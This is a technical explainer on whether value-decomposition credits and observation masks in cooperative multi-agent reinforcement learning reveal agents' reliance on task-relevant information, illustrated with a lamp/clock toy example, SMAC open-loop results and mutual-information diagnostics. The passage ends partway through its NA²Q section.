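# Can Inspecting Per-Agent Contributions Show Whether Cooperating AI Agents Use Task-Relevant Information?

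## What the question means, and two teams to try it on

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI agents together, by trial and error, on one reward that the whole team shares. Researchers test it on simulated warehouse robots, units in strategy games and other jobs where no single agent can see or do everything. When the team scores well, the shared reward doesn't show which agent helped, so designers have built training methods that split the team's estimated value into parts for single agents or small groups. Some of these methods also display which features of its surroundings each agent supposedly attends to. One could easily conclude that these displays show whether an agent has picked up what matters for the task.

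Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023) took that step explicitly in *NA²Q*. This training method builds the team's value out of terms for single agents and pairs of agents. It also produces an observation mask for each agent, which gives each feature the agent observes a number between 0 and 1, displayed as that feature's importance. They write that the masks "help us diagnose whether each agent captures relevant-task information". Later they show heatmaps of the masks from one moment in a foraging game. Because the bright areas fall on food within the agent's sight, they call it "evident" that each agent captures such information "to make decisions". *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) extends the value terms from pairs to groups of any size.

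The word "captures" is ambiguous here. An agent's network might contain a piece of information that the agent never acts on. The agent might also act on something that merely coincided with that information during training. The credit that Liu and colleagues print above each heatmap measures something else, the weight that the agent's term carries in the team's value. Anyone auditing a trained team has to distinguish these three things and needs terms for them.

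### How a shared reward trains separate agents

Theorists call the setting a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes it as a loop. At each step, every agent picks an action based on local information, the environment moves to a new state, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives a single reward. Each agent observes only part of the state, so it usually does better if it remembers its local history $h_i$, the sequence of its own past actions and observations. Its policy is the rule that turns $h_i$ into an action. Commonly, a recurrent neural network compresses the history into an internal state that it updates at every step.

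Training often happens in a simulator, where the algorithm can use information that individual agents can't observe. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's history during training, but each agent acts only on its own history afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant paradigm for cooperative teams.

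NA²Q belongs to a branch of it, value decomposition, which works with two kinds of value. The joint value, $Q_{tot}$, is the estimated future team reward if all agents take a given combination of actions now. The individual value, $Q_i$, is the number agent $i$ computes for each of its own actions from its own history, and the trained agent takes whichever action has the highest $Q_i$. During training a mixing network combines the individual values into the joint one. In the simplest method, value decomposition networks (VDN), the mixing is plain addition:

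$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + \dots + Q_n(h_n, a_n)$$

QMIX, a widely used successor, combines the individual values with a neural network, constrained so that raising an individual value never lowers the joint value. Both methods compare $Q_{tot}$ with a target, the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of the next step's value, and adjust the agents' networks to shrink the gap, so one shared number trains separate agents. After training, the designers can drop the mixing network, since each agent needs only its individual values to act. Any credit the mixing network assigned therefore describes a component that is not used when the team acts.

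For the scheme to succeed, agents choosing separately must land on the combination that the joint value ranks highest. *QTRAN* (2019) named this condition Individual-Global-Max:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\big)$$

Suppose agent 1 values going left at 3 and right at 1, while agent 2 values left at 2 and right at 5. Adding their values gives 5 for left-left, 8 for left-right, 3 for right-left and 6 for right-right. The total is largest when each agent picks its own favourite, so neither needs to consult the other.

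The condition concerns only which action ranks highest, not how an agent's network arrived at that ranking. Agent 1's value of 3 for going left could come from seeing food on the left, or from a habit of going left that has always been rewarded. Amato also cautions that an individual value in VDN is technically a utility, which doesn't estimate any particular expected return and can be any number, as long as the agents' values add up to the right total.

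### Foraging and StarCraft

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments in two standard environments, and both come up constantly in this literature.

In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food. In the open-source version that Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues published in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), every agent and every item of food has a level. Agents next to an item can pick it up if their levels add up to at least the item's level, so a level-1 agent and a level-2 agent can together pick up a level-3 item that neither could pick up alone. Each agent has six actions: stay put, move in one of four directions, or pick up food. Its observation is a list of triplets giving the horizontal position, vertical position and level of each item and each agent, with (−1, −1, 0) for anything out of sight.

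Liu and colleagues used a 10×10 grid in which each agent sees the 5×5 square around itself. They trained one team of four agents with two items of food and one team of three agents with three items. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter variant of this environment, with a 3×3 field of view and food that no agent can collect alone. The environment suits interpretability work partly because a reader knows beforehand which features should matter, namely where the nearby food is, what level it has, and who is around to help. This is also a hazard, because a heatmap that matches the reader's expectations will look right whether or not the policy uses the features it highlights.

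*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduces a busier test, SMAC, based on combat in the game StarCraft II. Each unit in one army has its own agent, and the game's scripted AI controls the opposing army. An agent sees units within a radius of nine but can shoot only at enemies within a radius of six, so it has to move before it can fire on some of the enemies it sees. It observes each visible unit's distance, relative position, health, shield and type, as well as the last action of each visible ally. It can't distinguish a teammate beyond its sight range from a dead one. The full state of the map is available only during training. By default the team earns reward for damage, kills and victory, and researchers report the share of battles won.

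*SMACv2* (2022) sorts SMAC's 14 scenarios into even fights, fights against a larger enemy force, and scenarios that require a particular trick. Liu and colleagues took their SMAC illustrations from one of the trick scenarios, in which three long-range units called Stalkers face five Zealots. The Stalkers have to "kite" the Zealots, which means retreating while shooting so that the Zealots never close in.

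### Contribution, encoding and reliance

*Contribution* is how much of the team's value or reward a method ascribes to an agent or group, always relative to a stated method and baseline. Level-Based Foraging contains a simple example in its reward formula, as Papoudakis and colleagues give it:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{food level} \times \text{agent level}}{\text{sum of all food levels} \times \text{sum of loading agents' levels}}$$

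In a grid with two items, of levels 3 and 2, a level-2 agent and a level-1 agent load the larger item together. The level-2 agent's share is (3 × 2)/(5 × 3) = 0.4, and its partner's is 0.2. In the fully cooperative tasks all agents receive identical rewards, but the formula still measures each agent's contribution. It doesn't depend on what either agent saw, so a level-2 agent that reached the right square and chose "pick up" by chance would also get 0.4. Designers use subtler measures on trained networks, but this example shows that a well-defined contribution need not indicate whether an agent used task-relevant information.

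An agent's network *encodes* a piece of information if some readout can recover it from the agent's internal state, whether or not that information affects the agent's action. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict the information from the internal state. The choice of probe matters because a flexible classifier may recover information that a linear one misses.

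*Reliance* is about what the agent does. An agent relies on a piece of information $M$ if changing it, with all else held fixed, changes the agent's behaviour. In symbols, there are values $m_1$ and $m_2$ for which

$$P(a_i \mid do(M = m_1)) \neq P(a_i \mid do(M = m_2))$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets $M$ instead of waiting to observe it.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that a successful probe does not imply reliance. The proof uses an internal state that carries $M$ alongside another quantity $Z$, with an output that depends only on $Z$. A readout recovers $M$, but setting $M$ to a new value does not change the output.

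Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned an image network to count up to ten objects in simple pictures. At each layer, they tested whether a probe could read the count from the part of the internal state belonging to an object. They also transplanted that part from a run on a two-object picture into a run on a one-object picture, to see whether the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probe was more than 90% accurate, but the transplant had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but the transplant changed the answer to 2. So a probe can find information that a trained network no longer uses, and it can also do badly at a site that drives the output. The study tested one network on artificial images, with 20 pairs of pictures for the transplants, so it shows that these mismatches can occur but not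 how common they are.

Language researchers had run into a related problem earlier. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties such as the tense of a sentence about equally well whether or not the network's training task required them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should remove or change the information and check whether later computation changes as expected. None of these experiments involved teams of agents, but each agent's policy in a team is also a neural network with an internal state, and there is no obvious reason a shared reward would make everything in that state useful.

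Liu and colleagues seem to claim that agents rely on task-relevant information, since they use the phrase "to make decisions" and remark that people generally read such a mask as showing where the agent is "looking" when it decides. Information is *task-relevant* if its link with success follows from the rules of the task and so holds wherever the team will be used. A *spurious cue* is linked with success in training, but that link can fail elsewhere. In foraging, an item's level is task-relevant because, under the rules, it determines who can load the item. If the best food in the training grids happened to be in the north-east corner, "north-east" would be a spurious cue, and a policy could rely on it heavily and score well.

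In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) list finding biases learned from spurious correlations as a single-agent challenge, separate from the team challenge of measuring contribution. Looking inside the network won't distinguish relevant cues from spurious ones without knowledge of the task and of where the team is going next.

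### The lamp team and the clock team

In an invented example, two agents must lift a crate together. At each step, each agent either lifts or waits. When the crate becomes ready, a lamp wired to it lights. If both agents lift when the crate is ready, the team gets 10 points and the episode ends. The team loses 1 point for any other lift, whether by one agent alone or by both too early. Both agents can see the lamp and count the steps. In training, the crate always becomes ready at step 5.

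Now take two teams that have finished training. In the lamp team, each agent lifts when the lamp is lit. In the clock team, each agent lifts at step 5 and at no other time. Writing $L_t = 1$ for "the lamp is lit at step $t$", the two policies are:

$$\text{lamp team: lift} \iff L_t = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{clock team: lift} \iff t = 5$$

The two teams follow different rules, but they behave identically in the training episodes because the lamp lights at step 5 and the episode ends with the lift. Both teams wait for four steps, lift on the fifth and score 10. We therefore can't tell them apart from their reward or from a recording of their training behaviour, however long the recording is.

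The lamp is task-relevant because a ready crate causes it to light. The step number is a spurious cue because it matches readiness only when every crate is ready at the same step, as the training setup ensured. The clock team does as well as the lamp team when every crate keeps to that schedule, but not when a crate is early or late.

The clock team's habit is also a *convention*, a pattern of action that works without anyone reading the situation, because the teammates settled on it while training together. Such teams also exist in practice. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained agents that scored close to the maximum in a prediction game by using conventions that depended on neither their observations nor their memory.

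Suppose an auditor receives both teams without being told which is which. The networks are intact, with the mixing networks still attached, and the designers have supplied every credit, mask and attention weight (a learned number that sets how much each input counts in a calculation) that their methods can display. Which inspection could tell the teams apart?

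## Check whether the team needs or uses its observations at all

Before examining any credit or mask, the auditor should find out whether a team could do the task without its observations. If it could, a high score is no evidence that the agents use information from their surroundings.

To find out, the auditor trains several versions of the team that differ only in what the agents have to go on:

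- *Blind* agents receive no observations.
- *Clock-only* agents receive the number of the current step and their own identity.
- *Memoryless* agents receive the current observation, but their feed-forward networks carry nothing over to the next step.
- *Recurrent* agents receive the current observation and keep an internal state, so they can use their history.

The auditor then compares the versions' returns, the total reward per episode. The learning algorithm, training budget and random seeds should match across versions, but each version needs its own tuning, because a badly tuned blind team can fail at a task that a well-tuned one could do.

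The crate task from the invented example shows that a blind team can score lower than the lamp team even when the task doesn't require the lamp. A memoryless blind agent has the same input at every step, so it can't learn to wait four times and then lift. If both agents lift every time, the team loses 1 point at each of the first four steps and wins 10 at the fifth, for a total of 6. An auditor who compared that 6 with the lamp team's 10 would wrongly conclude that the task requires the lamp. A clock-only team also scores 10, and a recurrent blind team could too, because its internal state can count steps without observations.

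If a team deprived of some information performs as well as the full version, the task doesn't require that information. A worse result is less conclusive, because a different algorithm might still find a solution without it. Either way, the comparison tests what the task requires, not what a particular team uses. A team with observations may well use them even in a task that a team with only a clock could do.

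### StarCraft battles fought by the clock

Each SMAC scenario begins every battle with the same units in the same places. If the start and the effects of every action are fixed, some fixed sequence of joint actions is optimal, and a team could play it back. *SMACv2* calls policies *open-loop* if they depend only on the time step and the agent's identity, and *closed-loop* if they respond to observations.

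Benjamin Ellis and colleagues tested how well a team can do by playback alone by training open-loop and closed-loop teams with QMIX and with MAPPO, an algorithm that adjusts the agents' policies directly and uses the full state only to estimate values during training. On four scenarios, including one with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, the open-loop MAPPO team's win rate was indistinguishable from the closed-loop team's. With eight Marines against nine, and with 27 against 30, the open-loop team won much less often, though Ellis and colleagues still describe its win rates as high.

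One algorithm's failure to learn an open-loop policy is little evidence that a scenario requires observations. With two Colossi against 64 Zerglings, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing, but open-loop QMIX performed well. The open-loop approach failed altogether in only four scenarios: five Marines against six, six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, three Stalkers and five Zealots against a slightly larger force of the same units, and six Zealots holding a corridor against 24 Zerglings.

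The open-loop agents still had some information about the battle. According to the supplement to *SMACv2*, both versions had access to the list of actions available at each step. Agents can attack only enemies in range, so they could tell from this list which enemies were close. The experiment therefore shows that agents can win many of these battles with very little information, which is a slightly weaker finding than if they had won with a clock alone.

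In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues trained three QMIX teams per scenario and recorded thousands of their battles. They then trained a new network to predict each team's joint value with chosen features set to zero in both the agents' observations and the full state. If hiding a feature barely raises the prediction error, that feature adds little to what the network can infer from the remaining features and the passage of time. The table gives the error as a percentage of the average joint value.

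| Scenario | Nothing hidden | All ally and enemy features hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers vs 5 Zealots | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 27 Marines vs 30 Marines | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Corridor, 6 Zealots vs 24 Zerglings | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| 2 Colossi vs 64 Zerglings | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 6 Hydralisks vs 8 Zealots | 5.2% | 12% |
| 5 Marines vs 6 Marines | 14% | 21% |
| SMACv2, 5 Protoss units per side | 6.0% | 17.9% |
| SMACv2, 5 Terran units per side | 9.5% | 24.3% |
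| SMACv2, 5 Zerg units per side | 15.7% | 33% |

The top row is the kiting scenario from which Liu and colleagues took their StarCraft illustrations. Hiding every feature of every unit raises the error there by only about one percentage point, so the joint value of a trained QMIX team in that scenario can be predicted almost entirely from time. A model can therefore fit this value closely while containing little information about the Zealots.

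The agents may still need their observations to fight that battle. In the corridor scenario, the joint value is also predictable to within 8% with everything hidden, yet no open-loop team learned to win. The value of the whole battle can follow a regular course even when the choice between two actions at a critical moment depends on where the enemy stands. If those actions differ in value by only a few per cent, the prediction error can hide the difference. Masking features in this way therefore complements the comparison of returns but can't replace it.

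Masking one group of features at a time gives more detail. In the scenario with two Colossi against 64 Zerglings, hiding all the allies' features left the error almost unchanged, at 1.9%, but hiding only the enemies' health raised it to 5.5%.

The SMACv2 benchmark grew out of these findings. It draws the unit types and starting positions at random for each battle, so no single list of actions works for all of them. An open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any of the new scenarios. When Ellis and colleagues removed the random starting positions, ordinary MAPPO won nearly every battle, so those positions account for much of the difficulty.

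### Blind agents that predict each other

Random starts prevent a team from memorising the environment, but teammates can also memorise each other's behaviour. The Prediction Game, which Tessera and colleagues built in 2025, isolates this possibility. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the other three are choosing at the same step. The team's reward depends on the accuracy of these predictions. Each agent observes only its two neighbours' previous actions, so the game appears to require agents to model their partners from partial information.

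Tessera and colleagues trained sighted teams and blind ones. Their blind agents received nothing at all, not even the time step or their own past actions, and had to learn from reward alone. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that follow a fixed routine. These were the average returns over ten training runs:

| | Recurrent | Memoryless | Blind recurrent | Blind memoryless |
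|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two partners replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

A pure convention can explain the blind teams' success. If every agent sticks to one action, each can learn from the reward which actions the others have settled on, and then predict them perfectly without seeing anything.

The second row is more useful to an auditor. Sighted agents could see their neighbours' actions and could have used them to work out what the new partners were doing, but they did no better than agents that saw nothing. They had apparently learned to ignore what they saw because it never made a difference during training.

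To test whether the networks were too weak to learn anything better than a convention, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents from scratch alongside two of the routine-following partners. Such a partner repeats one action for a fixed number of steps and then moves on to the next, for example 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. It starts each episode at a random point in its cycle, so a convention fixed in advance cannot predict its actions. Recurrent agents learned to identify the cycle and predict the partner, memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The same architecture that had relied on a convention could therefore learn to predict its partners when the task required it.

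Such conventions also appear outside purpose-built games. In MaBrax, where separate agents control parts of one simulated robot's body, blind agents earned non-trivial returns on several robots, even without a clock.

### Six measurements on a trained team

Retraining reveals what a task demands. To find out what a trained team does, an auditor can record its episodes and measure how strongly its actions depend on its observations and history. The usual measure is *mutual information*:

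$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. It is zero when the two are independent and can't exceed the entropy $H(Y)$, the total uncertainty about $Y$. The conditional version, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ when $Z$ is already known.

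*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2026) combines five such measures with a comparison of returns. Below, $O_i$ and $A_i$ are agent $i$'s current observation and action, $H_i$ is its memory, and $\tau_i$ is its record of observations and actions up to the previous step.

| Diagnostic | Formula | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Memory–reactive gap | $J(\pi_{\text{recurrent}}) - J(\pi_{\text{memoryless}})$ | Extra return from having a memory |
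| History–action relevance | $I(H_i; A_i \mid O_i)$ | What memory adds to the current observation in predicting the action |
| Observation–action relevance | $I(O_i; A_i)$ | How far the current observation predicts the action |
| Private information flow | $I(\tau_i, O_i; A_j \mid \tau_j, O_j)$ | What agent $i$'s view adds to agent $j$'s own view in predicting $j$'s action |
| Action–action coupling | $I(A_i; A_j \mid O_i, O_j)$ | Coordination within a single step |
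| Directed action information | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau_i; A_j \mid \tau_j)$ | How far $i$'s past predicts $j$'s present action, averaged over the episode's $T$ steps |

For the memory–reactive gap, $J$ is the average return. Tessera and colleagues pair recurrent and memoryless runs that share a seed, environment and algorithm, then use a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether memory raises the return by more than chance would explain. They divide each of the other five quantities by the most uncertainty it could have removed, which gives a value from 0 to 1. For instance, history–action relevance becomes $I(H_i; A_i \mid O_i) / H(A_i \mid O_i)$.

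Mutual information estimated from limited data tends to be above zero even when no dependence exists. To correct for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffle each agent's actions within each episode. An agent still takes every action as often as before, but the actions no longer line up with observations, memories or teammates. They recompute each measure on the shuffled data and count a property as present if the original value exceeds the shuffled average.

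They applied the diagnostics to 37 scenarios from seven benchmark suites. In MPE, simple particles move on a plane. SMAX is a fast reimplementation of the StarCraft battles. In Hanabi, a card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. In Overcooked, cooks share a kitchen. The table shows how many scenarios had each property.

| Suite | Memory raises return | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed information over time |
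|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

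History–action relevance exceeded its shuffled average in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved the return in only 16. In the other 21, the agents' memories helped predict their actions without measurably helping the team. An auditor who inferred that a team needed its history because that history helped predict its actions would often be wrong.

Both numbers are somewhat less firm than they look. For a property to count as present, its measurement only has to be above the *average* of the shuffled values, which pure noise would manage about half the time. Tessera and colleagues also take the highest value across agents and then across training methods, so a property counts as absent only if no agent shows it under any method. They are therefore cautious about reporting that a property is absent, but they accept weaker evidence that it is present.

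The memory–reactive gap has a different weakness, which is that it can reflect how hard recurrent networks are to train. On MaBrax's ant robot, the median return of recurrent teams was about 1,028 points below that of their memoryless counterparts, even though a recurrent network can in principle ignore its memory and copy any memoryless policy. The lack of a significant gap in Hanabi therefore doesn't show that memory is useless there. Tessera and colleagues attribute that result to algorithms that fail to exploit the recurrent architecture.

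#### What private information flow can tell an auditor

Overcooked provides the best check on the diagnostics because its designers changed how much the agents can see. Every agent observes the whole kitchen in the first version, while the second hides some information from each agent that its teammate may have. Private information flow appeared in one of five layouts in the first version and nine of eleven in the second. Tessera and colleagues take this as validation, and the measure's response to a known design change is encouraging.

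The problem with the formula is that private information flow should be zero in every scenario for agents that act separately. After training, agent $j$ chooses its action from its own history and observation, perhaps with some private randomness. Given that exact history and observation, agent $i$'s view can't add any information about $j$'s action.

The positive values must then come largely from approximation. Tessera and colleagues represent the history by a network's internal state or a short window of recent steps, and they estimate the information from finite samples of complicated data. The calculation therefore represents agent $j$'s knowledge imperfectly, and agent $i$'s view can supply some of what is missing. History–action relevance has a similar problem. It should be zero for memoryless agents, which have no history to act on, but the estimate is 0.03 on the SMAX map with five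 Marines against six.

Shuffling the actions doesn't solve this, since it also breaks the link between $j$'s action and $j$'s own observation. The contrast between the two Overcooked versions still suggests that the estimate depends on how information is spread across the team. But "26 of 37" isn't necessarily the number of scenarios in which one agent's private knowledge reaches another.

Directed action information avoids the difficulty because it leaves out $j$'s current observation, through which a teammate's past can legitimately reach $j$. In the MPE task Speaker–Listener, a stationary speaker sees the goal and can only send short messages to a listener that has to move there. Directed action information was over 0.15 in this task, higher than in the other two MPE tasks, which makes sense because the listener depends on the speaker's messages.

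#### Adding noise to the observations

All five information measures come from watching the team. Tessera and colleagues also ran a small test in which they disturbed what the agents saw. They added random noise to each observed feature, scaled to at most half of that feature's normal variation:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0, (k\sigma_x)^2\big), \qquad 0 \le k \le 0.5$$

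For memoryless agents on two MPE tasks, observation–action relevance was high in Simple Spread, where agents have to cover different landmarks without communicating, and much lower in Simple Reference, where agents tell each other about their goals. Returns also fell more steeply under noise in Simple Spread, as expected if its agents depended more on what they saw.

Two tasks can't establish a general relationship, particularly when they differ in so many other ways. Tessera and colleagues caution that their measures capture "statistical dependence rather than causal relationships". As in the lamp and clock example, an action can depend statistically on something the agent never consults. They also write that high mutual information doesn't guarantee sensitivity to noise, and that low values don't necessarily mean that structured coordination is absent.

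### The measurements on the lamp team and the clock team

Over steps 1 to 5 of a training episode, the lamp is lit once and each agent lifts once, at the same step. Pick one of the five steps at random. The chance of a lift is 1/5, and knowing whether the lamp is lit removes all doubt about the action. The mutual information between lamp and action therefore equals the full entropy of the action:

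$$I(L;A) = H(A) = -\tfrac{1}{5}\log_2\tfrac{1}{5} - \tfrac{4}{5}\log_2\tfrac{4}{5} \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

The calculation does not depend on which team produced the data, and the result is 0.72 bits for both. The clock team ignores the lamp, but its lifts always coincide with the light.

A careful auditor might suspect the clock and condition on the step number $t$. At step 3, say, the lamp is always off and both agents always wait. Neither quantity varies, so neither can carry information about the other. The same is true of every other step:

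$$I(L;A \mid t) = 0$$

This is also the result for both teams. Conditioning on the step correctly removes the clock team's apparent use of the lamp, but it also hides the lamp team's real use of it. The reverse calculation doesn't distinguish the teams either. Step number and action share 0.72 bits in both teams, and they share none after conditioning on whether the lamp is lit.

To apply the published diagnostics, we treat the lamp as the agent's observation and the step count as something it keeps in memory. Observation–action relevance is 0.72/0.72 = 1, the highest possible score, so the clock team looks like a team that reacts only to what it sees. History–action relevance is zero bits, even though the clock team acts only on its memory. Its normalised version is 0/0 because, once the lamp is known, there is no uncertainty about the action left to divide by. Tessera and colleagues had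 the same problem in some of their scenarios and marked the values as undefined.

The shuffled baseline doesn't show whether the clock team uses its observations either. Shuffling the team's actions moves each lift to a random step, which destroys the match with the lamp and brings the mutual information close to zero over many episodes. The real value of 0.72 bits is well above that. Shuffling can show that the match isn't a coincidence, but the training schedule is enough to produce it.

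The two teams' training recordings are identical, so any analysis of them, whether by correlation, information measure or trained classifier, must give the same result for both teams.

Retraining shows the auditor that a clock is enough to score 10, but not which cue these particular agents learned to use. To find that out, the auditor needs evidence that the training recordings don't contain, either from inside the networks or from new episodes in which the lamp doesn't match the schedule.

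## Read the value terms of each agent

With the mixing network still attached, the auditor can look at how each agent's individual value enters the joint value. Most designs fit one formula, which Liu and colleagues use to compare them:

$$Q_{tot} = f_0(s) + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \alpha_k \hat{Q}_k$$

Each term $\hat{Q}_k$ depends on one or more individual values, and the weight $\alpha_k$ sets how much the term counts. The baseline $f_0(s)$ depends on the state $s$ of the whole environment and is not assigned to any agent. Designs differ mainly in which agents' values each term uses and in what determines the weights.

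### VDN: a plain sum

VDN has no baseline. Every weight is 1 and every term is one agent's individual value, so the auditor can read the terms directly.

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) checked such terms in a game called Fetch. Two agents cross a map to pick up items and carry them back to a drop point. The team earns 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery. The agents learned only from the team's reward, but the researchers also logged which agent had earned each reward and plotted this alongside the two terms. Each agent's term generally predicted that agent's own rewards. In one highlighted moment, agent 2's term spiked just before it delivered an item.

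The log makes this reading unusually trustworthy, although the plot covers only one game. Fetch also suits the method because each reward comes from one agent's action. If the team's reward is a sum of separate rewards for each agent, the joint value is also a sum, though several ways of dividing it among the agents may give the same total.

A sum works badly when the reward depends on a combination of actions. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two steps. In the first step, Agent 1 chooses between a game that always gives a reward of 7 and a game with the payoffs below. The table also shows the values VDN learned for the second game.

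| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | pays 0, VDN learned −1.87 | pays 1, VDN learned 2.31 |
| Agent 1 plays B | pays 1, VDN learned 2.33 | pays 8, VDN learned 6.51 |

When each cell in the payoff table is a sum of two individual values, the two diagonals must have the same total. The true payoffs add up to 8 on one diagonal and 2 on the other. VDN's estimates add up to 4.64 on both, and every cell is wrong. Its estimate for the best outcome was 6.51 instead of 8, so the team chose the game that pays 7. An auditor who read only the two terms would find no sign that most of the 8 points depend on both agents playing B.

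### QMIX: a mixture that hides the shares

QMIX learned all four payoffs correctly. If $\mathbf{q}$ is the list of individual values, its mixing network computes

$$Q_{tot} = \mathbf{w}_2(s)^\top\, \mathrm{ELU}\big(W_1(s)\,\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}_1(s)\big) + b_2(s)$$

ELU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and flattens negative ones. Separate networks produce the nonnegative weights $W_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ from the state, so a higher individual value never lowers the joint value. But each unit in the middle layer adds up values from all the agents before applying ELU to the total, so the terms correspond to units, and the network has no separate number for an agent's share.

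The auditor can still calculate a slope, $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_i$, which measures how fast the joint value rises with agent $i$'s individual value. This slope generally also depends on the other agents' values, which makes it hard to interpret as a share. But Rashid and colleagues found that the learned mixing was close to linear in the StarCraft battles they examined. With two Colossi against 64 Zerglings, they saw noticeable curvature only towards the end of a 53-step battle. With three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, the mixing was approximately linear at every step. On those maps, the slopes work much like the weights in a weighted sum, so the shares are easier to read than the architecture suggests.

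A state-dependent baseline also makes agents' contributions harder to interpret, because its value isn't assigned to any agent. Rashid and colleagues added such a baseline to VDN, and the team did better than with plain VDN in the three scenarios they tested. In several StarCraft scenarios, the joint value follows such a regular course that a network can predict it with every unit's features hidden. A baseline could in principle carry much of that value, and the agents' terms would then contain only the remainder.

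### Qatten and QPLEX: attention-based weights

Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Qatten*, make the weights explicit:

$$Q_{tot} \approx c(s) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h(s) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_{i,h}\, Q_i$$

The network has $H$ attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights, and the experiments used four. In each head, agent $i$'s weight $\lambda_{i,h}$ depends on how well a learned summary of the agent's features, such as its position, matches a summary of the whole state. The weights in a head sum to 1, and the head itself is weighted by $w_h(s)$. Agent $i$'s total weight is therefore $\sum_h w_h(s)\lambda_{i,h}$, which an auditor can calculate at any step.

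A large total weight means that the joint value responds strongly to this agent's individual value. The individual value may still be small, and the agent may not have noticed anything in particular. Yang and colleagues' derivation of the formula also applies only near the team's best action and assumes that actions vary continuously, whereas StarCraft agents choose from a fixed list.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, use attention differently. After rescaling each individual value with information about the whole team, they split it into two parts. $V_i$ is the value of the agent's best action. The advantage, $A_i$, is the value of the action it actually takes minus $V_i$, so it is zero for the best action and otherwise at most zero. The joint value is

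$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, A_i, \qquad \lambda_i > 0$$

where the attention weights $\lambda_i$ depend on every agent's history and action.

Suppose an agent values lifting at 3 and waiting at 1. Then $V_i$ is 3, and the advantage is 0 for lifting and −2 for waiting. If the agent lifts, its part of the joint value is 3 regardless of its attention weight. If it waits, its part is 1.2 with a weight of 0.9 and 2.8 with a weight of 0.1.

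A trained team takes its best actions, so the QPLEX attention weights an auditor records will multiply zero at every step. Training doesn't directly correct the weights for these actions either, because changing them doesn't change the joint value or the error. The weights affect the joint value only when an agent departs from its best action, and then they determine how much it falls. A chart of the weights from ordinary play therefore doesn't show how the agents' values make up the total.

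The labels on such charts can add to the confusion. *ContriQ* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) calculates a separate attention weight for every pair of ally and enemy and calls it the ally's "contribution" to attacking that enemy. The network then multiplies this weight by the ally's individual value, so in the terms used here the weight is a credit.

### NA²Q: shape functions for agents and pairs

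NA²Q gives every agent and every pair of agents its own term:

$$Q_{tot} = \underbrace{f_0(s)}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i} \alpha_i\, f_i(Q_i)}_{\text{single agents}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i<j} \alpha_{ij}\, f_{ij}(Q_i, Q_j)}_{\text{pairs}}$$

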